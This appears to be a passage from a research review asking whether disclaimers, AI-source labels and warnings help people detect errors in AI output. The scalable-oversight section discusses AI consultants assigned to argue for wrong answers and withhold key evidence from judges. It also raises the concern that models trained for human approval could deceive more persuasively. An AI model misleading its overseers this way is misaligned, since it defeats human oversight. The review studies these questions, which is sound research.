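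The game looked more effective in one of the five papers. Among 13,564 online players, discrimination rose from 0.88 to 0.91, and ratings of true news hardly changed. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham suspect that the choice of headlines explains this result. The true headlines stated well-known facts, such as that President Trump wanted to build a wall on the Mexican border, and players rated them 6.10 out of 7 before the game. People who are certain that a headline is true will keep believing it even if they become more suspicious in general. In the experiment with 96 players, the true headlines were obscure (one was about television ratings for the Super Bowl), and the shift toward doubt was clear.

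This objection could apply to the AI warning too, since the warning also appeared to lower the credibility of fabricated answers but not genuine ones. People believed the genuine answers much less firmly than the headline about the wall, however. The answers scored about 4 out of 5, and the control group was unsure about 19% of them. If the warning had made people doubt answers in general, some "unsure" ratings should have moved to "inaccurate" and some "somewhat accurate" ratings to "unsure". Neither the "inaccurate" nor the "unsure" share grew by more than about a percentage point. Some genuine answers were well-known facts, which may have hidden a little extra doubt, but probably not much.

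Researchers also disagree about the games. In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. They found that both games and videos improved discrimination without making people more skeptical in general. Sander van der Linden, a co-author, also co-wrote the original study of Bad News. The meta-analysis covers far more experiments than the earlier reanalysis and also separates discrimination from bias, so the claim that inoculation only makes people more skeptical now looks too sweeping.

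Even if the games work, they are a poor guide to disclaimers, because they teach people to look for particular tricks and a disclaimer does not. This makes the games more like a directed instruction than a general warning. Practice with feedback, which a disclaimer also lacks, may add to the benefit. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues improved people's ability to tell true from false by adding such exercises to the games.

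The news experiments also differ from the AI experiment in ways that could explain the different results. An article about a flood of misinformation is a stronger message than one line under an answer, and it may suggest a higher error rate. Readers also have little basis for judging an obscure headline, while the fabricated AI answers often contained a detail that readers could recognize as wrong using common sense. When Nahar and colleagues asked participants why they had judged content to be fabricated, 58% mentioned logical errors and 58% a lack of common sense. A warning is more likely to improve judgment when an attentive reader can see the flaw.

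### Do people heed disclaimers on AI products?

Outside that experiment, there is little sign that disclaimers change what people do with AI output. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed studies of how people handle false but plausible answers from AI, and concluded that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they examined. In an experiment by Kıyak and colleagues, warning medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how they took its advice on diagnoses. In another experiment, by Spearing and colleagues, interventions focused on the source made people more skeptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of specific false claims.

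The second result is a reason for caution about questionnaires, because people can report more distrust without judging any particular answer differently. Blanchard and colleagues therefore separate three things that studies often conflate: whether people doubt an answer, whether they check it and whether they act on it. Most of the studies they reviewed measured only whether people acted on the answer, so when a warning fails, it is often unclear whether people ignored it, believed it but didn't check, or checked and missed the error.

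Making people acknowledge a disclaimer doesn't seem to help much either. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) includes an experiment in which 669 writers received an AI-written paragraph expressing their political opinion. Writers in the warned groups had to dismiss a pop-up before editing the paragraph and again before choosing between it and their own. Some pop-ups gave specific warnings, such as that AI tends to make a person's opinion seem more extreme. Without a disclaimer, writers edited 23% of the AI paragraphs and strictly preferred the AI's version 58% of the time, and none of the disclaimers changed either figure significantly. The writers knew their own opinions better than anyone else did, so ignorance is unlikely to explain this. They may have noticed the distortion and accepted it in exchange for better prose. The result is therefore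 better evidence of what people will tolerate than of whether they can detect errors.

A disclaimer could backfire by making the AI seem candid. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) asked 52 people to rate short advisory texts on finance, medicine and AI, with a disclaimer at the top, at the end or nowhere. One participant commented that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits, which made the participant more confident in it. But this is one remark from a small survey, not a measured effect. Todkar also suggests that people overlook familiar banners, because for the texts about AI, people reported no more influence from a banner than from no disclaimer. But the measure is too unreliable to support this, because across all topics, people who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, barely below the 3.23 to 3.40 that people gave to real ones.

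People may nonetheless stop noticing a warning they see under every answer. *Safety Nudges* (2026), which tested real-time warnings in ChatGPT and Claude for about a week, cites computer security research in which users paid less and less attention to repeated warnings. It recommends saving warnings for serious concerns and limiting redundant ones. Its trial was too short to show what happens over months of use, and so was the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, whose participants saw the warning 18 times in a single sitting of about 15 minutes. The modest benefit in that experiment may therefore be close to the most that a permanent disclaimer can achieve.

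A concrete example of an error may make a stronger impression. For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, nearly all of whom used AI chatbots, and showed them an example of a false answer. Asked how such errors had affected their trust, 49% reported no change and 31% a significant loss. Some of those who reported a significant loss had apparently never heard of the problem before the survey. One wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure." Such general doubt does not help the reader decide which of those answers were wrong.

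Information about where an AI system tends to fail looks more useful than a general warning. Blanchard and colleagues describe experiments by Cabrera and colleagues in which such information helped people catch errors and rely on the AI more appropriately in three kinds of task. A disclaimer could likewise tell readers what to check, for example by saying that the model often invents citations.

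## Judges told that their adviser may be arguing for the wrong answer

Some experiments go further than a disclaimer and tell reviewers that their adviser may be trying to mislead them. These experiments come from research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. In consultancy, a single adviser argues to a judge for one answer, which may be wrong. In debate, two advisers argue for opposing answers and the judge picks one. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a consultancy judge.

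### An adviser who is wrong half the time

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, asked judges hard questions about science fiction stories that the judges couldn't read. Each question had two possible answers. In consultancy, a coin flip decided whether the consultant would argue for the right answer or the wrong one. The consultant had the full story and could write 1,500 characters per round, including up to 500 of quotations. The software highlighted genuine quotations, so a consultant could leave out an awkward passage but couldn't pass off an invented quotation as verified. In debate, two people with the full story split that allowance between them.

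Judges could ask questions. After each round they gave a probability for each answer, then either stopped or paid a small penalty to continue. Their score was

log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × (number of times they continued)

A judge who stopped immediately and gave each answer a 50% probability would score −1. Giving the right answer 90% scores −0.15 before the penalty, but giving it only 10% scores −3.32, so confident mistakes lower the score sharply. The researchers paid judges by the hour regardless of score, but ranked them on a leaderboard.

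The judges had good reason to be suspicious. The 19 participants, most of them university debaters, served as both judges and debaters, so they knew the debater's role firsthand. In feedback sessions they also shared advice, such as not to trust a consultant merely for being responsive, and to ask for the text around each quotation.

| Adviser | Sessions | Judges' accuracy | Average rounds | Average score |
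|---|---|---|---|---|
| One human consultant | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| Two human debaters | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| One GPT-4 consultant | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |
| Two GPT-4 debaters | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |

The difference between human debate and human consultancy was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). The researchers added consultancy months after they began collecting debates, so the mix of participants differed. The difference remained barely significant after an adjustment for which judges took part (p = 0.049).

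Judges with a human consultant scored worse than if they had reported 50% confidence and stopped. The penalty for extra rounds explains only part of this. Someone who was right 74% of the time and always reported 74% confidence would have averaged about −1.0 after that penalty. The judges averaged −1.24 because they were too sure of some wrong answers, even though they knew the consultant might be deceiving them.

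### How far suspicion can go

When the adviser is wrong half the time and there are only two answers, accuracy is

½ × hit rate + ½ × (1 − false-alarm rate)

where wrong advice counts as the flawed output. A judge who accepts everything gets 50%, and so does a judge who rejects everything or flips a coin. Blanket suspicion is therefore worth exactly as much as blanket trust, and a judge can beat 50% only by telling good advice from bad. (This assumes that the judge can't guess the answer from the question alone. In most debates, judges' opening probabilities were indeed close to 50%.)

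Human consultants arguing for the wrong answer deceived judges 40% of the time, so the judges' hit rate was 60%. If right and wrong assignments were equally common, the overall accuracy of 74% implies that judges accepted about 88% of right advice, a false-alarm rate of about 12%. These rates give a d′ of about 1.4 and a c of about +0.5. The positive c means that judges leaned towards trust, even though they knew that half the consultants were arguing for the wrong answer.

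Being more suspicious would hardly have helped the judges. With the same d′, a neutral judge would have been right about 76% of the time, only 2 points more often than they were. A judge who caught 90% of wrong advice would have rejected about 44% of right advice and scored 73%. No change of criterion would have raised their accuracy to the 84% that judges achieved in debate. These estimates are rough, since there were probably only about 48 consultancies of each kind, but the judges' lower accuracy seems to be due to lower sensitivity.

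With GPT-4, by contrast, judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. This implies a d′ of about 1.8 and a c of about −0.2, so they leaned towards doubt. GPT-4 lied badly, and Michael and colleagues suggest that this gave it away. Judges still had some doubt when it argued for the right answer and there was no lie to catch.

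Most advisers people use are right more than half the time, which makes suspicion less worthwhile. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, judges with the hit and false-alarm rates found for human consultants would do better than accepting every answer only when more than about one answer in six is wrong. But judges who knew that the adviser was usually right would presumably have been less suspicious.

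### The errors that remained

Michael and colleagues read transcripts of the sessions judges got wrong and labeled the causes, often more than one per session. In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge couldn't get the key evidence from a consultant who was arguing for the wrong answer. In 24%, the consultant appealed to a mistaken intuition the judge had, and in 20% the judge overlooked a clear argument for the right answer. In 46% of the failed debates, the debater with the right answer left out important evidence. Judges overlooked a clear argument in 38%, and in a third they stopped too soon, either after one round or just after changing their minds.

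One question, which the researchers picked as an illustration, shows why suspicion wasn't enough. In a spy story, a Russian agent called Pashkov sells weapons to two Cubans. The judge had to decide whether Pashkov wanted the Cubans to make trouble for the Americans or to take the blame for his own scheme. The consultant argued for the first answer, which was wrong. The judge asked what a dishonest debater would say for the other side, insisted on verified quotations, and requested the opening and the ending of the story. After 11 rounds the judge chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence, saying "evidence could be being hidden here". The consultant had hidden the fact that Pashkov planted the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car. In a debate on the same question, the debater arguing for the right answer quoted the passage about the invoice, and the judge reached 99% confidence in that answer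 after three rounds.

The judge in the consultancy had the right suspicion but no good way to act on it. A consultant can say that the story contains no good evidence for the other side whether their own answer is right or wrong, so the judge learns very little from that reply. In a debate, an opponent who has read the story has a strong incentive to quote any such evidence, so the judge learns more when the opponent quotes none.

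Suspicion sometimes worked in consultancy. Another judge had to decide whether the main benefit of becoming a "changeling" was superhuman powers or a shorter prison sentence in exchange for labor. The consultant argued for superhuman powers. The judge noticed gaps between the quotations and asked the consultant to fill in specific ones. One of these gaps contained the statement that hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling, and the judge switched to the right answer. Suspicion helped this judge decide what to check, but the process took nine rounds and required the consultant's cooperation, and Michael and colleagues call the outcome atypical.

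A larger experiment, reported in Khan, Hughes and colleagues' *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), supports this account. It used the same kind of question with AI advisers and labeled errors in a similar way. In 74% of failed consultancies, the judge couldn't extract the key evidence from a consultant with the wrong answer. The judge was labeled too trusting in only 14%, for going along with the consultant despite having seen no plausible evidence. If those labels are right, more suspicion would have prevented about one error in seven. The labels involve some judgment, since a judge who can't get the evidence could still reject the answer. But that judge would also reject honest consultants who had no contrary evidence to show.

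### Why arguments helped in some experiments and not in others

Two earlier experiments found that opposing arguments didn't help. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 194 online workers 90 seconds to choose between two answers to a question about a story, which they could search. In some tasks the workers also saw quotations chosen to support each answer, and in others they saw both the quotations and a written argument for each side. Accuracy was 63–70% with the story alone, 72–74% with quotations, and 68–72% with quotations and arguments, depending on how the researchers had chosen the wrong answer.

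In a follow-up survey to this experiment, 51 of the 91 workers who answered said they had used the arguments, while 21 said they had mistrusted and ignored them, either from the start or after finding them misleading. Mistrust had no relationship with accuracy. This is weak evidence about the effect of stance, because workers chose their own stance and because ignoring an argument is different from examining it skeptically.

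In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish and colleagues added counter-arguments, allowed five minutes per judgment and kept only the better half of their judges. Judges chose the right answer 75% of the time without arguments and 72% of the time with arguments and counter-arguments, a difference that was not significant.

The researchers then changed the bonuses so that judges should abstain unless they were at least 75% sure, up from 60%. This mainly made judges answer less often. Among judges who saw both rounds of arguments, wrong answers fell from 21% to 13%, but right answers also fell, from 72% to 65%. The share of given answers that were right rose from 78% to 83%, but the researchers found no significant effect of the bonuses on this measure.

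Khan and colleagues got a much better result. Their judges averaged 60% with no help, 78% with a consultant and 88% with a debate. Several differences could explain the contrast with Parrish and colleagues:

- **Access to the story.** The judges in the 2022 experiments could look for the answer themselves, and got about 75% right from the story and quotations. Khan's judges couldn't see the story, so they had more to gain from an adviser and no choice but to rely on one.
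- **Quotations.** Parrish and colleagues tested what arguments add for someone who already has quotations from both sides. Khan and colleagues tested debates that supplied the quotations too, so some of their gain may come from the quotations.
- **Interaction.** Michael and colleagues suspected that letting judges ask questions made debate more useful. But Khan's judges were equally accurate whether they questioned the debaters or only read a finished transcript, so this probably isn't the main reason.
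- **Adviser skill.** In Michael's experiment, GPT-4 offered less than half as much quoted text per round as people did and often repeated itself, and debate was no better than consultancy. Khan and colleagues used a newer version, GPT-4 Turbo, had it draft each argument 16 times, and kept the draft that an AI judge found most persuasive.

Quotations seem especially important. When Khan and colleagues used an AI model as the judge, it did much better with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments, and worst with arguments alone. This fits the 2022 finding that quotations helped people and arguments didn't. Of the 16 human judges who answered their survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. So debate may work mainly because it gives someone an incentive to find the passage the other side would rather leave out. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, a debater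 could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer is right.

Suspicion also becomes less useful as advisers become more skilled. Khan and colleagues found that an AI judge's verdicts became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive, although more persuasive debaters made them more accurate. In Michael's experiment, human judges similarly did worse with skilled human consultants than with GPT-4. This is a concern if developers train models to win people's approval, because a judge who can catch today's clumsy deceptions may miss more skillful ones.

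### More recent experiments

Later work with human judges has moved from short stories to factual claims. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and people who doubted the scientific consensus on it, and had them judge claims in 448 consultancies, each with a single adviser, and 448 debates. Debate led to higher accuracy in both groups. Among people with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after the session, consultancy raised confidence about twice as much as debate did (20.0% against 9.9%), so a single adviser can strengthen a mistaken belief that it didn't cause.

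In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges' accuracy rose significantly, from 41% before a debate to 58% after it. But a before-and-after comparison can't show whether one adviser would have helped as much, or whether the judges' suspicion contributed.

*Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of how people's existing beliefs affect oversight, notes objections to using consultancy as a benchmark when researchers assign the consultant's answer. An ordinary AI model usually gives the answer its training favors and isn't told to argue for the opposite answer half the time. Consultancy results are therefore better evidence about deliberate deception than about everyday mistakes, which may show up differently in the text.

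### The missing comparison

None of these experiments isolates the effect of the warning. They varied the number of advisers, the advisers' skill or the evidence, but judges in every condition could know that someone might be arguing for a wrong answer. Judges in human consultancy were 74% accurate, but this result doesn't show how much their wariness helped. Unwarned judges might have accepted nearly everything and scored close to 50%, or they might have noticed the same weak arguments and done almost as well.

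A direct test would show the same finished consultancy transcripts, half of them arguing for the right answer, to two randomly assigned groups of judges and tell only one group how the researchers assigned the answers. Some of Khan's transcripts would suit this test because an AI model questioned the consultant, so a human judge's suspicion couldn't alter what the consultant wrote.

The notice also combines two messages, that the adviser is often wrong and that it may be hiding evidence on purpose. A third group could be told only that half the answers are wrong. If the group warned of deception did no better than the third group, the benefit would come from knowing the error rate. Finished transcripts can't show whether a warning helps judges ask for the right passages, but a separate version with live questioning could test this.

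## Reviewers told that the work came from an AI

Debate judges know that an adviser may have a motive to mislead, while reviewers told only that the work came from an AI have less to go on. The effect of this label is easier to isolate, though, because researchers can show everyone the same work and change only its stated source. Such experiments have produced quite different results. In one, teachers deferred to the AI. In another, programmers worked harder and fixed more bugs. In a third, which included both sound and flawed work, the label made no detectable difference.

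### A wrong mark from a colleague or an AI

For *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos recruited 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student's exercise in a familiar subject, with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, and then gave the mark they thought it deserved. The researchers told about half of the teachers that the suggested mark came from a colleague, and told the rest that it came from an algorithmic grading system.

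The suggested mark was always wrong. In the harsh version, four of the student's five answers were right, so the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version, only one answer was right, so the fair mark was 2. Teachers had a list of which answers were correct and could work out the fair mark by counting. The experiment therefore tested mainly whether teachers would overrule the suggested mark, not whether they could see that it was wrong.

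The researchers measured the gap between each teacher's mark and the fair mark. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged had a gap of 3 points.

| Suggested mark | Average gap, colleague | Average gap, AI | Estimated effect of the AI label | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.384 | 1.584 | +0.300 | 0.104 to 0.496 |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.930 | 1.813 | −0.108 | −0.627 to 0.412 |

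The estimates adjust for the teachers' subject, county, experience and other characteristics. The paper's headline figure of about 22% is the 0.300 effect as a share of the 1.384-point gap under the colleague label. The raw averages differ by only 0.200, or about 14%, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

Either way, the effect of the label was small compared with the error that remained under both labels. Even teachers who blamed a colleague for the harsh mark, and had the list of correct answers in front of them, gave marks that were on average 1.4 points from the fair mark. Some of this is probably anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number you have just seen. But every teacher saw a suggested mark, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap anchoring explains. Some teachers may simply have thought that a student with one right answer deserved more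 than a 2.

The experiment doesn't show that the label makes no difference when an AI is too generous, because the interval for the lenient version includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. Goulas and colleagues report that the label's effect differed significantly between the two versions in a combined analysis. But treating the two estimates in the table as independent gives a difference of about 0.41 points, with a rough interval from −0.15 to 0.96. The difference between the versions is therefore less certain than the label's effect on harsh marks.

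No teacher saw a correct mark, so a false-alarm rate can't be calculated either. Teachers who deferred to the AI's harsh marks might have deferred as much to sound ones. The label would then have raised their criterion for overruling a mark without affecting their sensitivity. A general reluctance to overrule AI should also have widened the gap for lenient marks. The estimate for lenient marks is slightly in the opposite direction, but it is too imprecise to settle the matter.

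### Did the teachers think the AI was more competent?

After giving their marks, teachers rated the grader's intent, ability, comprehension, responsibility and fairness, each from −5 to +5. Goulas and colleagues used these ratings in a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. They attribute about 73% of the AI label's effect on harsh marks to perceived ability. Megalokonomou gives the same explanation in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*: "When it's being strict, people read that as competence."

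The ratings don't fit this explanation, because teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both versions. The problem is clearest from how an indirect effect is calculated:

indirect effect = (effect of the AI label on rated ability) × (effect of rated ability on the gap)

The first term is negative, since the AI label lowered the ratings. The indirect effect for harsh marks is +0.218, so the second term must be negative too. That would mean teachers who thought the grader more able corrected the harsh mark more. If they had instead deferred to graders they considered able, the lower ratings of the AI should have led them to correct its marks more, and the indirect effect should have been negative.

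For lenient marks, the signs are consistent, since the AI got lower ability ratings, higher ability ratings went with larger gaps, and the indirect effect was negative (−0.285). For harsh marks, however, Goulas and colleagues write that the AI label went with higher perceived competence than the human label, which contradicts their description of the ratings.

They also point out that teachers rated the AI less able than a colleague by a smaller margin when the mark was harsh than when it was lenient. This might help explain why the label's effect differed between the two versions, but it can't explain why teachers deferred more to the AI than to a colleague over the same harsh mark, even though they still considered the AI less able.

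Teachers judged the AI about the same whether it was harsh or lenient, so the ratings don't show that strictness made it look competent. Their view of the colleague did change, and harshness seems to have lowered it. Perhaps an unfairly low mark makes a colleague look careless or unkind, so teachers feel freer to overrule the mark, while they don't hold harshness against a machine. This is a guess, but it fits the ratings better than the idea that the AI impressed teachers.

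Even if the signs were consistent, the analysis would be weak evidence about causes. A teacher who has just raised a mark by three points has a reason to rate the original grader as less able, so the correction may have caused the ratings. The researchers sensibly asked for the ratings afterwards to avoid influencing the marks, and they call the analysis suggestive. They also attribute about 47% of the effect to perceived responsibility. Added to the 73% for ability, that makes about 120%, so the two can't be separate shares of the effect.

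Monash Business School also reports that younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark. The estimated effect was larger in these groups, at 0.44 to 0.49 points, but the intervals for some groups overlap, and Goulas and colleagues advise caution about the differences.

### Doubts that did not lead to corrections

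On the same scale from −5 to +5, the teachers were on average neutral about whether AI can grade fairly (0.03), slightly unwilling to let it grade (−1.03), and tended to think that doing so would be unethical (−1.33). Of those who wrote down reservations, about three in four mentioned moral or ethical blind spots, mainly that AI can't take account of a student's circumstances. One teacher asked whether an AI could know that a student had missed lessons through illness.

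Worries like these are mostly reasons to raise a mark. One would therefore expect skeptical teachers to be especially quick to correct a harsh mark from an AI, yet they corrected it less than the same mark from a colleague. This isn't strictly a contradiction, because a teacher can oppose AI grading as a policy and still see little wrong with a particular mark. But it does show that general doubt about a technology need not make people doubt the output in front of them. (Whether the most distrustful individuals catch more errors is a separate question, which requires measuring attitudes beforehand.)

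Programmers also express more doubt about AI work than their decisions in experiments show. For *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners about pull requests (code changes submitted for review). Most said they initially trusted changes written mainly by AI less than changes written by people. But the researchers asked about the two kinds side by side, which may have encouraged people to report a difference.

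### Code with an AI label

In *The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) had 385 participants review code and accept or reject a proposed revision, which was labeled as either human or AI work. Some revisions were correct and others weren't, so the experiment could detect both misses (accepting an incorrect revision) and false alarms (rejecting a correct one). The label had no statistically supported effect on either, but reviewers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex.

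Of these experiments, this one best tests whether an AI label improves judgment or only makes reviewers reject more, and it found no sign of either. But it doesn't rule out a moderate effect. If the researchers divided participants evenly, about 96 people with each label judged an incorrect revision, and the margin of error on the difference in miss rates would be about 14 percentage points either way.

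A larger experiment at Microsoft also found no effect, but it measured ratings and comments rather than whether reviewers found errors. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 engineers each reviewed four pieces of code. A sentence in the accompanying message stated that the author had or hadn't used AI. This made no detectable difference to ratings of the code or its author, or to the number of comments. Three of the four pieces contained planted bugs, but the researchers didn't score whether reviewers found them.

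Nearly all of these engineers (97.8%) used AI to write code themselves, so they may have learned little from the disclosure. The researchers didn't highlight it or check whether people remembered it, so some may not have noticed it. Butler and colleagues contrast their result with a study at a Chinese technology company, in which Gai and colleagues found that reviewers rated engineers who used AI as 9% less competent, a penalty that came from reviewers who hadn't adopted AI.

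In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) did find a benefit from disclosure when participants had to fix code, not only judge it. They gave 28 people, mostly students, three Java programs containing code by GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. The code had 12 known bugs, and participants had 20 minutes per program to find and fix them. The researchers told a randomly chosen half that Copilot had written the code. Of the 14 people they didn't tell, 11 later said they hadn't realized that an AI wrote it.

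The informed group fixed 57.7% of the bugs and the uninformed group 44.6% (p = 0.042), a difference of about 1.6 bugs per person. Informed participants did better on eight of the bugs, worse on one and equally well on three. They also reported more effort. They used the editor's tools for searching and tracing code more often, 4.6 times per task against 2.8, although this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.078).

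With 14 people in each group, the improvement only just reached statistical significance, and the true effect could be close to zero. Tang and colleagues also didn't count how often people changed code that was already correct, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. But participants got credit only for successful repairs, and being more willing to object would not by itself have helped them fix more bugs. If the effect is real, the label probably changed how people worked.

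Knowing that the work came from an AI may have affected where reviewers looked. Several participants expected AI to be reliable on syntax and weaker on logic, and one said that knowing the source would make them concentrate on the logic. For such a person, the label works a little like an instruction to check the logic. Tang and colleagues also suggest that informed participants paid more attention to the comments, which had served as Copilot's prompts. Their eye-tracking data don't clearly support this, since the ratio they report implies that the informed group spent more time on code relative to comments.

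### Longer looks at the same code

An AI label may make people look longer without making them look more effectively. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah and colleagues took code that people had written before AI coding assistants became available and labeled parts of it as the work of a fictional tool, CodeForgeAI. Thirty-two practitioners reviewed four files each while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Other participants saw each labeled passage without the label, so differences in the code can't explain the result.

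Reviewers spent longer looking at labeled code, especially when it was complex. The label added about 15 seconds (60%) for one 25-line passage and almost no time for very short ones. The average length of the eye's jumps between fixations (brief pauses) did not change. Khojah and colleagues treat short jumps as a sign of thorough reading, so they conclude that reviewers took more time without being more thorough.

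This conclusion goes too far. A person who reads every line twice spends twice as long on the code with eye jumps of the same length, and the second reading may well reveal a bug. Khojah and colleagues cite research in which people who looked longer at buggy code found more bugs. They had planted faults in the files and could have tested this directly, but they chose not to score detection and told participants so.

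Besides naming the source, the label showed the supposed prompt, and the editor highlighted the labeled passage. Fourteen participants said they had used the prompt, some as a specification to check the code against and others as an explanation of what the code did. Some of the extra time may therefore come from a useful comparison of the code with the prompt, or just from the highlighting drawing attention, rather than from distrust of AI.

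### Why the effects differ

The teachers already had an answer in front of them and could leave a mark close to 5 without doing any work, whereas the participants who repaired Copilot's code would have failed the task if they had left the code alone. People can find it very hard to resist an answer they can already see. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions from a supposed AI. Very experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

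These figures don't isolate the effect of an AI label, since no radiologists received the same suggestions from a supposed colleague. They also overstate the harm of incorrect suggestions compared with no suggestion, because the correct suggestions presumably helped.

Seeing an answer can't be the whole explanation, because reviewers in the experiment by Singh and colleagues also had a finished revision that they could simply accept, and the AI label didn't make them accept more incorrect ones. Anchoring explains why teachers stayed too close to 5 under both labels, but not why they stayed closer when the 5 was attributed to an AI. The direction of the error may matter. A mark can be unfairly harsh, and teachers may forgive harshness more easily in a machine than in a colleague. A code revision that doesn't work is neither harsh nor lenient, so the reviewer has less reason to consider whether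 it came from an AI or a person.

The tasks also differed in how much extra effort could help. The teachers had a list of correct answers, so more careful checking would have revealed nothing new, and the label could affect only their willingness to overrule. The programmers had to search for flaws that were hard to find, but they could run the code, trace it through the files and use a debugger. If the label made them work harder, they had a good chance of finding something. An AI label is therefore more likely to improve sensitivity when flaws are hard to see and reviewers have a way to check for them.

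Telling reviewers that work came from an AI could make them better or worse at finding flaws, depending on how they believe AI fails. In Khojah and colleagues' experiment, 12 of the 32 participants said that they judged code labeled as AI-generated by different criteria. Those who trusted AI more expected sound logic and looked for poor style or inconsistency, while those who trusted it less concentrated on the logic. The label could therefore make reviewers worse at finding flaws they don't associate with AI.

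In other settings, the label may simply create doubt. Goulas and colleagues cite an experiment by Altay and Gilardi (2024), who found that people are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated even when they are true or written by a person. Doubting true headlines as well as false ones suggests that the label lowers the criterion for rejection, much as some general warnings about misinformation do.

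These explanations are tentative. The experiments differed in profession, payment, time and the wording of the label, and none varied both the task and the source. An informative experiment would give people the same labeled program and randomly assign some to judge it and others to repair it.

### Showing or hiding the source

If labels can distort judgments, one obvious remedy is blinding, or hiding the source from the reviewer. The Microsoft experiment gives good reason to hide the author's rank. Engineers rated the same code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when it appeared under a junior title rather than a senior one, but they didn't leave more comments on it. They apparently didn't find more to object to, so the title seems to have changed their standards more than how closely they read the code.

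The bias may be large enough to matter in practice. Butler and colleagues cite an analysis of more than two million code reviews at Google, in which senior engineers had about 62% lower odds of facing strong pushback than junior ones. They estimate very roughly that bias against identical work could account for a third of that difference. The rest may reflect real differences in the code, which a reviewer can assess without knowing the author's title.

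The case for hiding AI involvement is weaker, because reviewers who see no label may still make assumptions about the source. In Tang and colleagues' study, most participants who weren't told that the code came from an AI didn't realize it, and some may have assumed that a person had written it. Removing an AI label can therefore replace a true belief with a false one. It also removes potentially useful information, such as the prompt, which lets a reviewer compare the request with the output.

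*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that reviewers may stop noticing an AI label if nearly every change carries one, and points out that a label doesn't verify anything by itself. A label for a whole pull request may also hide the fact that an AI wrote one part and a person repaired another. It is probably more useful to mark the specific passages the AI wrote and link them to the prompt and any later human edits.

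For tasks like grading, the order of information may matter more than the label. Teachers could give their own mark before seeing the suggested one, and learn who or what had suggested it only after comparing the two. They would have no number to anchor on, and a three-point disagreement would be obvious. This may not work, since making an independent assessment didn't help the physicians mentioned earlier, but the teachers would at least have to justify moving away from their own mark.

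Megalokonomou recommends training that shows people how and when their own judgment is likely to fail, because she thinks telling them that AI can be wrong isn't enough. For code, Rahman and colleagues propose experiments that compare a label alone with a label accompanied by evidence about the change, and that measure defect detection as well as confidence and time.

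## Reviewers who already like or distrust AI

To find out whether people who distrust AI catch more of its errors, researchers need to measure attitudes before the review. The grading experiment measured them afterwards, but Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, surveyed people a week before giving them an AI's work to check.

### Checking an AI's emissions figures

The 2,784 participants were online workers in the United States. Each saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, along with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from each table, such as 533 tonnes for a company's 2020 emissions in one category. Participants marked each figure correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the wrong figures themselves, imitating errors that language models had made on similar tables, and they knew the right values from an earlier expert review.

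Everyone saw the same three tables first. Beck and colleagues scored only the other seven, where four of the AI's figures were wrong and three were right. They call accepting a wrong figure (a miss) "undercorrection" and rejecting a right one (a false alarm) "overcorrection".

The survey had six questions about AI and automation, each answered on a seven-point scale. Of the 3,187 people who took it, 1,230 went on to check the figures. The researchers recruited the other 1,554 reviewers without the survey, so more than half have no attitude score.

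People who were less favorable to AI missed fewer errors, rejected more correct figures and were more accurate overall. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025), a dissertation with an earlier analysis of the same data, gives enough detail to estimate d′ and c. The rates below are those its regression model predicts for the baseline type of reviewer, Asian women aged 18 to 34 who were among the fastest quarter of participants and had no bonus or extra task. Other types have different rates, but the gaps between the two attitude groups are similar.

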